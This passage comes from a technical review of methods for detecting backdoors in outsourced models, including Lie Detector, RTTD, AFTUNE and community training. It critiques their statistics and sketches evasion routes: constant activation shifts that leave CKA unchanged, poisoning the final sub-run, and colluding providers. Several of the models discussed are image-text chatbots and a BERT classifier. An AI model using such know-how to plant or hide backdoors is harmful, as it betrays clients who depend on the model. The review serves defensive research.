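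This formula follows the researchers' explanation, but the signs in their equations are different. They define the CKA loss as 1 − CKA and write that they maximise it, yet their combined formula minimises it, which would make the two models agree. They also put a minus sign in front of the classifier's output loss, so minimising the formula would push images away from the target class. That would make sense if the label were the true one, but they describe it as the target. Anyone rebuilding the method from the paper should probably follow the explanation and ignore the signs in the equations.

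The formula also requires the target class, which a real client wouldn't know. The client would presumably have to repeat the search for every class, treating each model in turn as the suspect. That means 10 searches per model for CIFAR-10 and 200 for TinyImageNet. For LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about images, the output loss depends on the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, which is much harder to guess than a class. The main text also gives no cut-off for deciding whether a search has found something.

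The recovered pattern only has to activate the same backdoor as the attacker's trigger; it doesn't have to look like that trigger. ISSBA, one of the attacks in the experiments, puts a different invisible trigger on each image, so no single mask and pattern could reproduce them all.

### The fine-tuning test

A successful search doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because it may have found an accidental weakness in a clean model. So the client fine-tunes both models on 10% of the clean data, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, and measures each model's ASR before and after. It flags a model as backdoored if

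$$\mathrm{ASR}(f) - \mathrm{ASR}(f') > 0.2$$

where $f'$ is the fine-tuned model. A fall from 99% to 60% counts as a backdoor. A fall from 99% to 85% doesn't. The idea is that training on clean data weakens a planted backdoor, while an accidental weakness mostly stays.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the fine-tuning step by leaving it out. The trigger search alone wrongly flagged 10% of clean ResNet-18 models, 20% of clean models for four other architectures, and 30% for Mini-GPT4, another chatbot that handles images. With fine-tuning, the false positive rate was 0 for all six architectures, and the detection rate stayed at 90% or 100%. This is a large improvement for a simple rule, but they tested only one attack on each architecture.

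The rule's weak point is a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, because the rule treats survival as a sign that a model is clean. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign backdoor partly survived retraining, and Hu and colleagues designed theirs to survive it. A backdoor that works on less than 20% of triggered inputs also passes, since its ASR can't fall by 20 percentage points. The outcome must also depend on how aggressively the client fine-tunes, but the main text doesn't give a learning rate or a number of passes through the data. A client that fine-tuned too aggressively might start flagging clean models again.

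### Detection rates

Unless otherwise stated, the researchers poisoned 10% of the training data. They tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each attack on ResNet-18, and 10 of each for each attack on CLIP and LLaVA. The attacks on ResNet-18 were the visible patch from *BadNets*, ISSBA, and Blended, which lays a faint pattern over the image. The table compares Lie Detector with two methods that examine one model at a time, DECREE for ResNet-18 and SEER for CLIP and LLaVA. Where results differed between attacks, the table shows the lowest and the highest.

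| Model and dataset | Lie Detector: detected | Lie Detector: false positives | Other method: detected | Other method: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% | 90–97.5% | 0–5% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 97.5–100% | 0–5% | 92.5–97.5% | 0–10% |
| CLIP, Caltech101 | 95–100% | 0–5% | 90–100% | 0% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 90–95% | 0–5% | 87.5–95% | 0–10% |
| LLaVA, COCO | 92.5–95% | 0–5% | 80–85% | 10–15% |
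| LLaVA, Flickr-30K | 90% | 5–10% | 80% | 5–10% |

These figures come from the preprint. In the abstract of the published version, Wang and colleagues report that Lie Detector improves on the best earlier methods by 4.4% for supervised learning (ResNet-18), 1.7% for self-supervised learning (CLIP) and 10.6% for autoregressive learning (LLaVA). The preprint's abstract gives 5.4%, 1.6% and 11.9%. In the preprint's tables, however, the average gap between Lie Detector and SEER is 1.7 percentage points for CLIP and 10.6 for LLaVA, which matches the published figures.

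For CLIP, hiring a second provider gained very little over a method that needs only one model. The gain on LLaVA is larger, but two of the other methods in that comparison, TED and MM-BD, did surprisingly badly. They detected 10% to 15% of the backdoored LLaVA models and flagged 45% to 55% of the clean ones, so reversing their results would have made them more accurate. The researchers had extended both methods to new kinds of models, and something may have gone wrong in the process, which makes SEER the fairer comparison.

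Lie Detector also states that the method reached 100% detection across all six architectures, whatever their size, but the paper's table for that experiment lists 90% for CLIP and LLaVA and 80% for Mini-GPT4.

The perfect scores are less conclusive because the samples were small. If the true false positive rate were 14%, a test of 20 clean models would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. A test of 10 clean models would do so about as often if the rate were 26%.

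A more basic problem is that neither of two plausible meanings of "detection success rate" fits all the TinyImageNet results. If it is the share of backdoored models that a method flagged, Lie Detector's 97.5% would mean 19.5 models out of 20. If it is the share of correct verdicts on all 40 models, backdoored and clean, 97.5% would mean 39 out of 40, and Lie Detector's false positive rate of 5% fits the one mistake. But Neural Cleanse, an older method, has a detection rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 40% on the same task. If it wrongly flagged 8 of the 20 clean models, it got the other 12 right, so at least 30% of its verdicts were correct, not 10%.

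The CLIP and LLaVA results have the same problem. A false positive rate of 5% would be half a model out of 10, and DECREE's detection rate of 87.0% on one task doesn't correspond to a whole number of models out of 10, 20 or 40. Averaging over repeated runs would explain most of these figures. The researchers say their results were stable across random seeds, but not how many runs went into each number. This doesn't eliminate the detector's advantage on LLaVA, but differences of two or three percentage points are weak evidence.

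The main text also doesn't report a run with no similarity term, which would turn Lie Detector into an ordinary trigger search on one model followed by fine-tuning. The researchers did swap CKA for three other similarity measures and found that CKA worked best. But the missing run matters most to a client deciding whether to pay a second provider, because without it the client can't tell how much of the success comes from comparing two models.

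The 10% poisoning rate also deserves some suspicion, because an attacker has no reason to stay at it. It means 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, while 75 were enough in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that the success of detectors based on trigger search depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the model on the poisoned data. Backdoors were significantly harder to detect when this training was either gentler or more aggressive than usual. That paper tested language models, and Lie Detector may hold up better.

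### What the client and the attacker know

Wang and colleagues assume that the client has no access to the training data, but also that the client supplies the clean dataset, which their method uses in both the trigger search and fine-tuning. These assumptions are compatible if "training data" means the records that the provider actually trained on, including the poisoned ones. The client still needs clean data of its own, and if the providers trained partly on private records that the client never held, it would have to collect similar images itself. It's unclear how well the fine-tuning test would work with those.

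The client also needs enough hardware to search and fine-tune. For a small image classifier, this takes much less compute than training from scratch, but it could still be too much for some clients.

Lie Detector assumes that the attacker may know everything about the architecture and the training but not how the client will check the model. The researchers write that this assumption keeps the framework robust against adaptive attacks, but it only excludes such attacks from consideration. Lie Detector is now a published method, so a provider could train its model to evade it.

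The cats and dogs example suggests a way to do so. Adding a constant to all of a model's values does not change CKA, because the formula subtracts the average first. Suppose the backdoored model adds 20 to the value of every triggered picture, instead of giving each one a value near 10. The values 0, 1, 4 and 5 become 20, 21, 24 and 25, and CKA stays at 0.94. If the final layer assigns everything above 15 to the attacker's class, the backdoor works every time and the CKA term does not reveal it. A real attacker would need to train for this effect across hundreds of neurons, for example by penalising any other change the trigger makes in the fourth layer. The output loss might still reveal the trigger, but the client would have paid for a second model that did not help.

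### Whether similar features mean similar behaviour

To justify using CKA, Wang and colleagues claim as a theorem that two models' agreement on a task, $\rho_{task}$, is proportional to their CKA score.

$$\rho_{task}(f_1, f_2) \propto \mathrm{CKA}(\Phi_{f_1}, \Phi_{f_2})$$

Here $\Phi$ stands for a model's features. The main text contains no proof, and defines $\rho_{task}$ only loosely, as consistency in downstream performance. It would be better to call this a hypothesis. As a general mathematical claim it is false, because several kinds of change move the CKA score without changing what a model does:

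- **Moving one input.** *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes earlier work that started with two identical sets of features and shifted a single input in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, though the classes remained just as easy to separate.
- **Copying features.** *Contravariance Theory* (2026) contains a proof that duplicating features can drive linear CKA all the way to zero. The copies add no information, but they give some features far more weight than others.
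- **Adding noise.** *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a limit on CKA when one of two otherwise identical sets of features also contains a lot of irrelevant noise. The limit is roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the original features and $P$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 images, CKA could be no higher than about 0.1.

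The survey also describes researchers setting the CKA scores of several layers to values they chose, with almost no effect on the model's behaviour. This is more useful to a dishonest provider than the other tricks, which mostly lower the score. The provider doesn't have the other provider's model to compare with, but it has the same dataset and instructions, so it can train a clean model as a stand-in.

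The theorem could still be roughly true of models that nobody has tampered with. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024), which Wang and colleagues cite for CKA's properties, has evidence on this from a comparison of 64 vision models on 23 datasets. Models with similar features tended to perform similarly on datasets that cover a single domain. This correlation varied a lot on datasets that mix several domains, and was consistently low on specialised ones such as medical images. A hospital that outsources the training of a scan classifier is therefore in one of the settings where the theorem has the least support.

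Clean models can also differ from each other more than 0.872 suggests. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), models trained on the same task sometimes had noticeably different features when only the random seed changed. The variation shrank when each model learned several tasks. These models weren't image classifiers, so the numbers don't carry over. Still, a client would want to know how much two clean models normally differ before treating a low score as suspicious. Clean models from providers with only partly overlapping data would presumably differ even more.

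Optimising CKA instead of just measuring it carries a further risk. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) reports an experiment on neural recordings from different subjects, in which the researchers trained models to have higher CKA. The score rose on the training batches, but a separate similarity measure on new data fell slightly, from 0.153 to 0.135. Lie Detector lowers CKA instead of raising it, but its search could also find patterns that change little besides the score. This might be one reason the search alone flagged so many clean models.

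None of these results contradicts Lie Detector's detection rates. The method can work without a general law, as long as ordinary triggers disturb one model much more than the other. But the theorem is the researchers' reason for expecting success on attacks they didn't try, and it doesn't justify that expectation.

### When both models have the same backdoor

Wang and colleagues list three situations: both models are clean, one has a backdoor, or both do. They don't report results for each situation or explain how they paired the 20 clean and 20 backdoored models. If they always paired a backdoored model with a clean one, they never tested the hardest situation, where both models have backdoors.

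The comparison should still work if the two models have backdoors with different triggers. The second model shouldn't react to the first one's trigger, so it can serve as the clean partner, and the client can swap the roles to find the second trigger. Poison in shared records may be a problem, because both models can learn to react to the same trigger in the same way.

One might expect CKA to be high in that case, but it could be high or low. The two models may give all triggered images nearly the same features, and after subtracting the average, only small leftover differences remain. CKA scales these up, whether or not they mean anything. Adding a backdoor to the first model in the earlier example lowers the score instead of raising it:

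| Pictures | First model | Second model (backdoored) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with the trigger, first model clean | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 9, 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 |
| Four with the trigger, first model backdoored | 10, 10, 10, 9 | 9, 10, 10, 10 | 0.11 |
| A cat and a dog without the trigger, then with it, first model clean | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 5, 9, 10 | 0.15 |
| A cat and a dog without the trigger, then with it, first model backdoored | 0, 2, 10, 9 | 0, 5, 9, 10 | 0.88 |

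Lie Detector computes CKA only on altered images, as in the first two rows. A low score there doesn't mean that one of the models is clean. Mixing altered and unaltered images, as in the last two rows, works much better, because the score is low when only one model reacts to the trigger and high when both do. It would also expose the backdoor that adds 20 to everything, because the triggered images would be far from the others in only one of the models. This is only arithmetic on four images, but the change would be easy to test.

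Even with a mixed batch, CKA can't reveal a backdoor that both models share. It could make the search worse, because the CKA term rewards patterns that separate the models, and a shared trigger doesn't separate them. If the client weights CKA heavily, the search might miss the real trigger and find a quirk of one model instead.

The rest of the method doesn't require the models to differ. The output loss can recover a shared trigger from either model alone, and fine-tuning on clean data may then lower the attack success rate in both. So Lie Detector could still detect poison that both models share, in effect by running a single-model detector on each.

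That depends on the client's data being clean. If the poison was already in the source, the client's copy contains it too. In the earlier example with 180 poisoned records among 50,000, a random 10% sample for fine-tuning would include about 18 of them. Fine-tuning on that sample would keep reinforcing the backdoor in both models at the original poisoning rate of 0.36%. The ASR might then fall by less than 20 percentage points, and the client would clear both models. To avoid this, the client would need to fine-tune on images from a different source or have somebody inspect the 5,000 images first.

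## Repeating training steps at several providers: RTTD

Lie Detector compares two finished models, which can differ a good deal even when both providers are honest. If the client compares models during training instead, it can choose ones that had identical parameters a short time earlier, so those from honest providers will have had little chance to diverge. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD). One provider trains the whole model, and several others repeat some stretches of the training. If the first provider planted a backdoor during one of those stretches, its model should differ from the others.

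Programmers find bugs in a similar way, by giving several similar programs the same input and looking for one whose output differs. The client doesn't have to search for a trigger or guess the target class, and it needs little computing power of its own. But it needs a good number of honest providers.

### Splitting the training into sub-runs

In each training step, the provider runs a batch of records through the network and adjusts the parameters slightly. An RTTD client divides the $T$ training steps into sub-runs of $k$ steps each. A primary provider carries out all the sub-runs in order and returns the parameters after each sub-run. The client picks $m$ sub-runs at random and also sends the current parameters, the dataset and the instructions for these to the other $n-1$ providers. For each selected sub-run, it gets back $n$ models, all trained for $k$ steps from the same starting parameters.

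Chance affects short sub-runs less than complete runs. Complete honest runs end at different parameters, but as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, a few steps from a fixed state, with a fixed order of batches, give the same result apart from rounding. RTTD's sub-runs fall between these two cases. They last 2,000 steps in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, and each provider randomly shuffles and alters the images independently, so honest models still differ a little. Setting $k = 1$ would remove almost all of this variation, but the client would have to transfer the whole model after every step, and some providers might refuse such a short job.

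RTTD accepts small differences in the results and uses statistics to identify those that are too large. The client could require identical results, but ordinary hardware doesn't reliably produce them, and *OVIG* (2026) warns that the techniques for achieving this can add overhead or change how the training runs.

### The Zest distance

The client needs a single number for how far apart two models are. RTTD normally uses the Zest distance, which Jia, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Zest of LIME*, first used to detect stolen models and to study how models change when they unlearn data. It compares which parts of an image each model relies on:

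1. The client takes some reference images and divides each one into segments.
2. It hides random segments and records the model's answer to each altered image.
3. For each reference image, it fits a linear formula that predicts the answers from which segments are visible. The formula's weights show how much each segment counts towards each class.
4. It joins the weights for all the images into one long list, the model's signature, and calculates the cosine distance between the two models' signatures:

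$$d(a, b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Suppose a picture of a cat has four segments: the ears, the face, the body and a corner of the background. In one clean model their weights for the class "cat" are 3, 5, 2 and 0, and in another they are 3, 4, 3 and 0. The distance between these models is 0.03. A model with a backdoor might be unusually sensitive to the corner where its trigger goes, and have the weights 2, 3, 1 and 4. Its distance from the first clean model is 0.32. (These weights are invented, and a real signature covers many images and every class.)

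Jia and colleagues tried five distances, and under ordinary conditions all of them put the honest models in their own group. Two compare the parameters directly. A malicious provider can fool these by keeping its parameters close to the starting point, because networks with similar parameters can behave quite differently. A third compares the models' outputs on clean images, which an attacker would probably find easier to imitate than a Zest signature. CKA takes more computing and requires the activations inside the network, while Zest requires only the model's outputs.

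### Finding the honest models

The client doesn't know which providers are honest, so it has to assume that at least a share $r$ of them are. Take 16 providers and assume that at least half are honest. There are 120 pairs of models, and at least 28 of those pairs consist of two honest models. The client then judges the primary provider as follows:

1. It sorts the 120 distances from smallest to largest.
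2. It looks at every run of 28 consecutive distances and picks the run with the lowest variance. It treats this cluster as the distances between honest models.
3. It sorts the 15 distances between the primary provider's model and the others. If the primary provider is honest, at least 7 of them are distances to other honest models.
4. It compares runs of 7 consecutive distances from this list with the cluster, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If any run is compatible with the cluster, the provider passes.

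Step 2 relies on the distances between honest models being similar to each other, but not necessarily small. Malicious providers each have their own trigger and method, so the distances from their models to the honest models and to each other should vary widely.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether two groups of numbers could come from the same distribution. For any value $d$, let $F_1(d)$ be the share of the first group that is at or below $d$, and $F_2(d)$ the same share of the second group. The test uses the largest gap between them:

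$$D = \max_d |F_1(d) - F_2(d)|$$

If all 7 of the provider's distances are larger than all 28 in the cluster, the gap is 1. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution. RTTD rejects the provider when the p-value is below 0.01. The paper's pseudocode mistakenly reverses the inequality given in the text, so it would clear exactly the providers that should be rejected. The client can judge any of the other 15 providers in the same way, using the same cluster.

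### The chance of catching a backdoor, and the cost

Suppose an attacker can plant a working backdoor in a single training step. The client catches it only if that step falls in one of the $m$ repeated sub-runs, so the chance is

$$P = \frac{mk}{T}$$

This assumes that the statistical test never misses a poisoned sub-run. The other $n - 1$ providers each repeat $mk$ steps, so the extra training is

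$$mk(n-1)$$

In the CIFAR-10 example, training takes 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps, or 90,000 steps. With 12 providers and 5 repeated sub-runs, the chance of catching a backdoor inserted in a single step is 10,000/90,000, or 11%. The repeats add 110,000 training steps, or 122% of a normal run. Each further percentage point of detection requires extra training equal to about 11% of a normal run, so a 51% chance would require 562%. The client's own work, comparing the models on ten batches of reference images, takes only about as much computing as 1,100 training steps.

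Jia and colleagues expect to do better in practice because a backdoor can fade when later training doesn't reinforce it. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, this happened to backdoors from the beginning of training. An attacker may therefore have to keep poisoning. If it poisons 10 of the 45 sub-runs and the client checks 5 at random, the client has a 73% chance of checking at least one poisoned sub-run. With 20 poisoned sub-runs, the chance is 96%.

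An attacker could try to avoid this by poisoning only the last sub-run, which leaves the model no time to forget. Jia and colleagues reply that the primary provider doesn't know how many sub-runs there will be. But it might guess when the last one is near, because many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end and the client has to tell the provider which rate to use. The client could respond by always repeating the last few sub-runs. Forgetting also isn't guaranteed, since Hu and colleagues designed their backdoor to survive several rounds of clean training. An 11% chance of being caught may still deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it probably won't deter someone who has broken into the company's computers.

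### Results with 16 providers

Jia and colleagues simulated each provider on a separate machine with its own random seed. Eight providers were honest, and the other eight each used a different attack. Three added visible patches in the style of *BadNets*. One slightly warped the images (WaNet), one reduced their colours (BppAttack), and one blended in a partly hidden pattern (Adaptive Blend). The last two used versions of the Wasserstein backdoor, in which a second neural network generates a nearly invisible trigger. Several of these attacks require control of the training as well as the data.

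The main test repeated one sub-run halfway through training. On CIFAR-10, all the distances between honest models fell into a single narrow bar of the histogram, while the other distances were spread widely. Tests on German traffic signs and ImageNet, a much larger image collection, showed the same pattern.

Over 15 runs with different datasets and settings, RTTD judged 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%. The paper's abstract presents this figure as the share of malicious providers that RTTD identified, but RTTD caught all 120 of them. Its one mistake was a false alarm about one of the 120 honest providers, which is about the rate to expect at a significance level of 0.01. Jia and colleagues point out that a level of 0.001 would have avoided the mistake, but they knew this only after seeing the results. The 240 verdicts are weaker evidence than 240 separate tests would be, because the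 16 verdicts in each run depend on the same cluster and the runs reused the same few attacks.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, which examines one model at a time. It missed half of the backdoored models when the provider trained very gently on the poisoned images.

In the RTTD experiments, Jia and colleagues weakened any attack that would have lowered clean accuracy until the accuracy matched an honest model's. Some backdoors then worked only slightly more often than chance, but RTTD still caught them. For the Wasserstein backdoor, the distance from the honest models was large even when the trigger worked no more often than chance. This suggests that RTTD detects unusual training in general, not just backdoors. That helps against new attacks, but an honest provider that used a wrong setting by mistake might also look malicious.

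RTTD checks only what happened during the repeated sub-run. When the starting model already had a backdoor, RTTD correctly cleared the providers that trained it honestly from that point. So if the client doesn't check the sub-run in which the attacker plants a backdoor, later checks won't reveal it. The same problem arises when trainers work in sequence.

The check is also less reliable at the very start of training. Detection accuracy was only 74% for a sub-run there, when the parameters are still random and the first few batches can push them in very different directions. From about a quarter of the way through training, honest models stayed close together. Sub-runs of 400 to 4,000 steps worked well.

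RTTD failed when the client raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, because the honest models moved so far apart that the method could no longer find their cluster. Jia and colleagues consider this minor because the client chooses the learning rate, and in their experiments 0.01 gave the more accurate model anyway. But Berta and colleagues start their ordinary CIFAR-10 training at 0.1 and lower the rate gradually, so a client with a similar recipe might have to leave the early part of training unchecked.

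Jia and colleagues also tested RTTD on a BERT text classifier trained to sort news articles by topic, and it correctly identified all three honest and both malicious providers. Zest only works for classifiers, so RTTD in this form can't check a model that generates text. *PoTS* (2025) takes a related approach to large language models, comparing the provider's model with an auditor's at identical training steps. It focuses on the last layers, which are sensitive to backdoors. The auditor, too, must be able to train the model, which a client that outsources for lack of hardware can't do.

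### Attackers who know the method

Some of the simulated attackers knew which distance the client would use, and some also knew the exact reference images. They trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one. This brought the backdoored models closer to the honest ones, but even the best of five attempts stayed outside the honest range. Knowing the reference images made little difference, perhaps because the images in these datasets are so similar that an attacker can guess what the client will use.

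These results are encouraging, but they cover only two kinds of backdoor and one general strategy for hiding them. Jia and colleagues didn't find an attack to try against the CKA version, so its resistance is unknown.

### How many honest providers the test needs

Jia and colleagues looked for the smallest share of honest providers that would keep accuracy above 95%. It was 75% with 8 providers, 50% with 12 and 27.3% with 22, which is six honest providers every time. The reason is that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can't produce a small p-value from only a few numbers. If the two groups contain $a$ and $b$ distances and don't overlap at all, the exact p-value is

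$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{a+b}{a}}$$

| Honest providers | Distances in the cluster | Distances tested for one provider | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 0.0001 |

With three or four honest providers, the test cannot reject a provider at the 0.01 level, however unusual its model is. With five, it can do so only if there is almost no overlap, while six leave room for some more overlap.

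For smaller groups, Jia and colleagues replace the test with a rule based on how far each distance lies from the cluster's median. This rule produced no errors with five or more providers. They presumably used something like it for the text classifier, because the ordinary test can't work with three honest providers. They acknowledge that the rule's cut-off is arbitrary and fitted to their own results.

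With only three providers, one of them malicious, the client can send the same job to each provider five times and treat the results as coming from 15 providers. This worked in the RTTD experiment, but it comes close to violating the method's main assumption.

### When providers collude

RTTD assumes that malicious providers don't cooperate and don't use the same backdoor. If all eight malicious providers in the group of 16 instead return copies of one backdoored model, the 28 distances between those copies are all zero, with no variance. The client then mistakes the malicious providers for the honest cluster and treats the honest providers as malicious.

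In the experiment with three providers, the malicious one returned the same model five times. The 45 distances between honest models formed one cluster, and the 50 distances between honest and malicious models formed another. RTTD chose correctly only because the distances between honest models varied less. Jia and colleagues warn that RTTD could give many wrong verdicts once there are as many malicious providers as honest ones.

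Poison in the shared data has much the same effect as collusion. In RTTD the client sends every provider the same dataset, so if somebody poisoned it beforehand, the client clears every honest provider that learned the backdoor from it. RTTD might flag a provider that noticed the poisoned records and removed them. RTTD defends against training-level attackers and providers that poison their own copy, but not against poison added before the client sends out the data.

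### When providers hold different data

Because every provider in RTTD gets the full dataset, honest models differ only by chance. With partly overlapping datasets, they would also differ because they were trained on different records. Whether this matters depends on how even the overlap is. In the example of five providers with 18,000 records each, any two share 10,000, so the distances between honest models might all grow by a similar amount and still form a cluster, which is all RTTD requires.

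Uneven overlap is more dangerous. Take three honest providers, A, B and C, and a malicious one, D. A and B share most of their records, while C has mostly private ones. The distances in this table are invented:

| Pair of models | Everyone has the same data | Datasets overlap unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| A and C | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| A and D | 0.25 | 0.29 |
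| B and D | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| C and D | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The client looks for the three distances that vary least. If everyone has the same data, these are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, which are the three honest pairs. With uneven overlap, they are 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. Two distances in this supposedly honest cluster involve D, while B and C are involved in only one each. Four providers are too few for the statistical test, but the cluster would be just as misleading in a larger group. The only hospital with children's scans could look like an attacker for the same reason.

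The client could repeat sub-runs on the shared records only. Honest models would again differ only by chance, but a malicious provider could train honestly during these sub-runs and poison its private records at other times. It would know when the client was checking, because the job would contain no private records. If the client instead sent one provider's private records to all the others, those records would no longer be private. Jia and colleagues didn't test partial datasets, and finding out how much overlap RTTD requires would take experiments on a benchmark.

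### A trusted pool instead of honest providers

A client that can't find six honest providers could instead use the method proposed in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which needs only one. Several providers run the same program, and if their answers differ, an arbitration procedure works out which one is correct. The program has to give exactly the same result on different hardware, so the providers would have to use a software library, built by Arun and colleagues, that fixes the order of the arithmetic.

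Berta and colleagues' mystery-shopping test doesn't need a second provider at all, because the consumer-protection authority compares the model it orders with its own trusted pool. The pool contains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models, and the score for any model $\theta$ is its median distance from the clean ones:

$$s(\theta) = \mathrm{median}\{d(\theta, \theta_i) : \theta_i \text{ clean}\}$$

The authority knows which of its own models are clean and which are poisoned, and it chooses the cut-off that best separates them. RTTD has to infer which models are honest from the pattern of distances.

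The test looks for semantic backdoors, whose trigger is an unusual kind of natural image rather than an added pattern. For example, Berta and colleagues poisoned a CIFAR-10 model by adding photographs of fruit and vegetables labelled "horse" to its training data. They measured success with Youden's J, the share of poisoned models that the test catches plus the share of clean models that it clears, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1.

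With ordinary training and ordinary test images, J was 0.86 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, or 26 correct verdicts out of 28. It rose to 1 on both when the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the provider trains the model on images altered to mislead it. K-Arm, a method that searches for small triggers, scored 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0 on Imagenette with ordinary training. With only 28 models, the true J could be as low as 0.80 even when the measured score is perfect.

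The test was less accurate when some of the poisoned models came from a provider that knew the method and tried to hide the backdoor. In a mixed test on Imagenette with 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, J was 0.68 on average for pools of 28 models and 0.72 for a pool of 180, or about 84% and 86% correct. The authority got these results by comparing the models on images it generated from the suspect model to resemble whatever might activate a backdoor. With ordinary test images, J was 0.39 and 0.48. Enlarging the pool therefore helped only a little, and the choice of images mattered much more.

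Preparing the pool takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training one model, but the authority can reuse it as long as the task stays secret. Jia and colleagues similarly suggest that a client use RTTD to test providers on a trial dataset before hiring them. In both cases, a good result is only evidence of how the provider behaved on a trial job. A provider that suspects a test can behave well and then plant a backdoor in the next customer's model. The pool also requires the full training data, so Berta and colleagues' method can't test a service that relies on the provider's private records.

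### Auditing the training afterwards

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, check the actual job, and need only one provider. Their system, AFTUNE, is designed for companies that fine-tune a large model without letting the customer download it. The provider trains on its normal hardware and keeps records that the client can check later:

1. Before training, the client hashes its dataset and the provider publishes a hash of the starting model.
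2. The system divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps.
3. During training, the provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the client their hashes. It can't change the records afterwards without changing the hashes.
4. After training, the client picks some of the blocks. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider can't tamper with, recomputes them and reports whether the results match.

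The recomputed numbers only have to agree to within rounding error, so the provider doesn't need special hardware for training. For two language models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, the record-keeping lengthened training by 11% to 36%, depending on the size of the blocks. It also took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. RTTD's 122% looks high by comparison, but the 11% to 36% doesn't include the checking itself.

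If the provider tampered with $b$ blocks and the client checks a random share $\pi$ of all blocks, the chance of catching it is approximately

$$P \approx 1 - (1 - \pi)^b$$

Poisoned data can affect very few blocks. Jin and colleagues consider a provider that replaces 10% of 2,048 training examples and packs them into as few steps as possible. Checking a random 20% of all blocks catches the provider only 35.9% of the time. But the poisoned examples have to enter the network at its first layers, so the client can concentrate its checks on the blocks there. Checking 10% of all blocks this way catches the provider 97.8% of the time.

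That 10% appears to mean 10% of all blocks, not just those at the input. The paper's figures imply batches of 16 examples, so the 8-billion-parameter model would have about 128 blocks, 16 of them at the input. Ten percent of all blocks is about 13, and checking 13 of the 16 input blocks would catch at least one of two poisoned ones 97.5% of the time, close to the reported figure. Checking only two, roughly 10% of the input blocks, would do so 24% of the time. Each block takes about 48 seconds to check, so checking 13 one after another takes around ten minutes, compared with about one minute for the original training. The checks can run in parallel and don't occupy the provider's graphics processors.

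Unlike a comparison of dataset hashes, AFTUNE also covers the network's inputs at each step, so a substituted record produces a mismatch as soon as the client checks the record's block. This holds only if the trusted hardware is secure. AFTUNE also does not protect against records that were already poisoned when the client hashed them. If a provider contributed its own private records, an audit could at most confirm that the provider trained on the records it had committed to, and someone would still have to check whether those were clean.

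## Passing one model from trainer to trainer: community training

In community training, which researchers proposed in July 2026, each provider does a different stretch of the training, whereas in RTTD several providers repeat the same stretch. The client keeps a single model and picks a provider at random for every training step. A malicious provider can add poison only on its own turns, and the honest providers' turns may gradually erase the backdoor. The researchers call this erasure "backdoor absorption". It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned once they stop seeing examples of it.

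All the providers draw on one dataset, so the overlap is 100% and no provider has private records. A malicious provider poisons only the batches it trains on.

### The Markov chain

The researchers model this contest as a Markov chain, a system that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. If $f$ of the $n$ providers are malicious, the next step goes to a malicious provider with probability $p = f/n$ and to an honest one with probability $q = 1 - p$. Two numbers describe the backdoor:

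- The injection budget $\tau$ is the number of malicious steps needed to make the backdoor work, which in the experiments means an ASR of at least 50%.
- The absorption lifespan $\pi$ (not the number 3.14) is how many honest steps in a row a working backdoor can survive. One more honest step brings the ASR below the threshold.

The chain has $\tau$ injection states, $I_0$ to $I_{\tau-1}$, which count the attacker's progress. It also has $\pi + 1$ absorption states, $A_0$ to $A_\pi$, which count the honest steps since the last malicious one. The backdoor works in every absorption state, and any malicious step from one returns the chain to $A_0$.

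After $\pi + 1$ honest steps in a row, the chain falls back to $I_{\tau-1}$, where one malicious step is enough to restore the backdoor. The assumption that one step is enough is sensible, because *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few epochs of fine-tuning with a small number of poisoned samples brought the ASR of supposedly cleaned models back above 80% in most cases. Models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same fine-tuning.

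The effect of an honest step before the backdoor works is less clear, so the researchers consider two extremes. In progress-preserving injection, honest steps do not change the attacker's progress. In progress-resetting injection, one honest step returns the chain to $I_0$, so the attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps in a row.

### A small example

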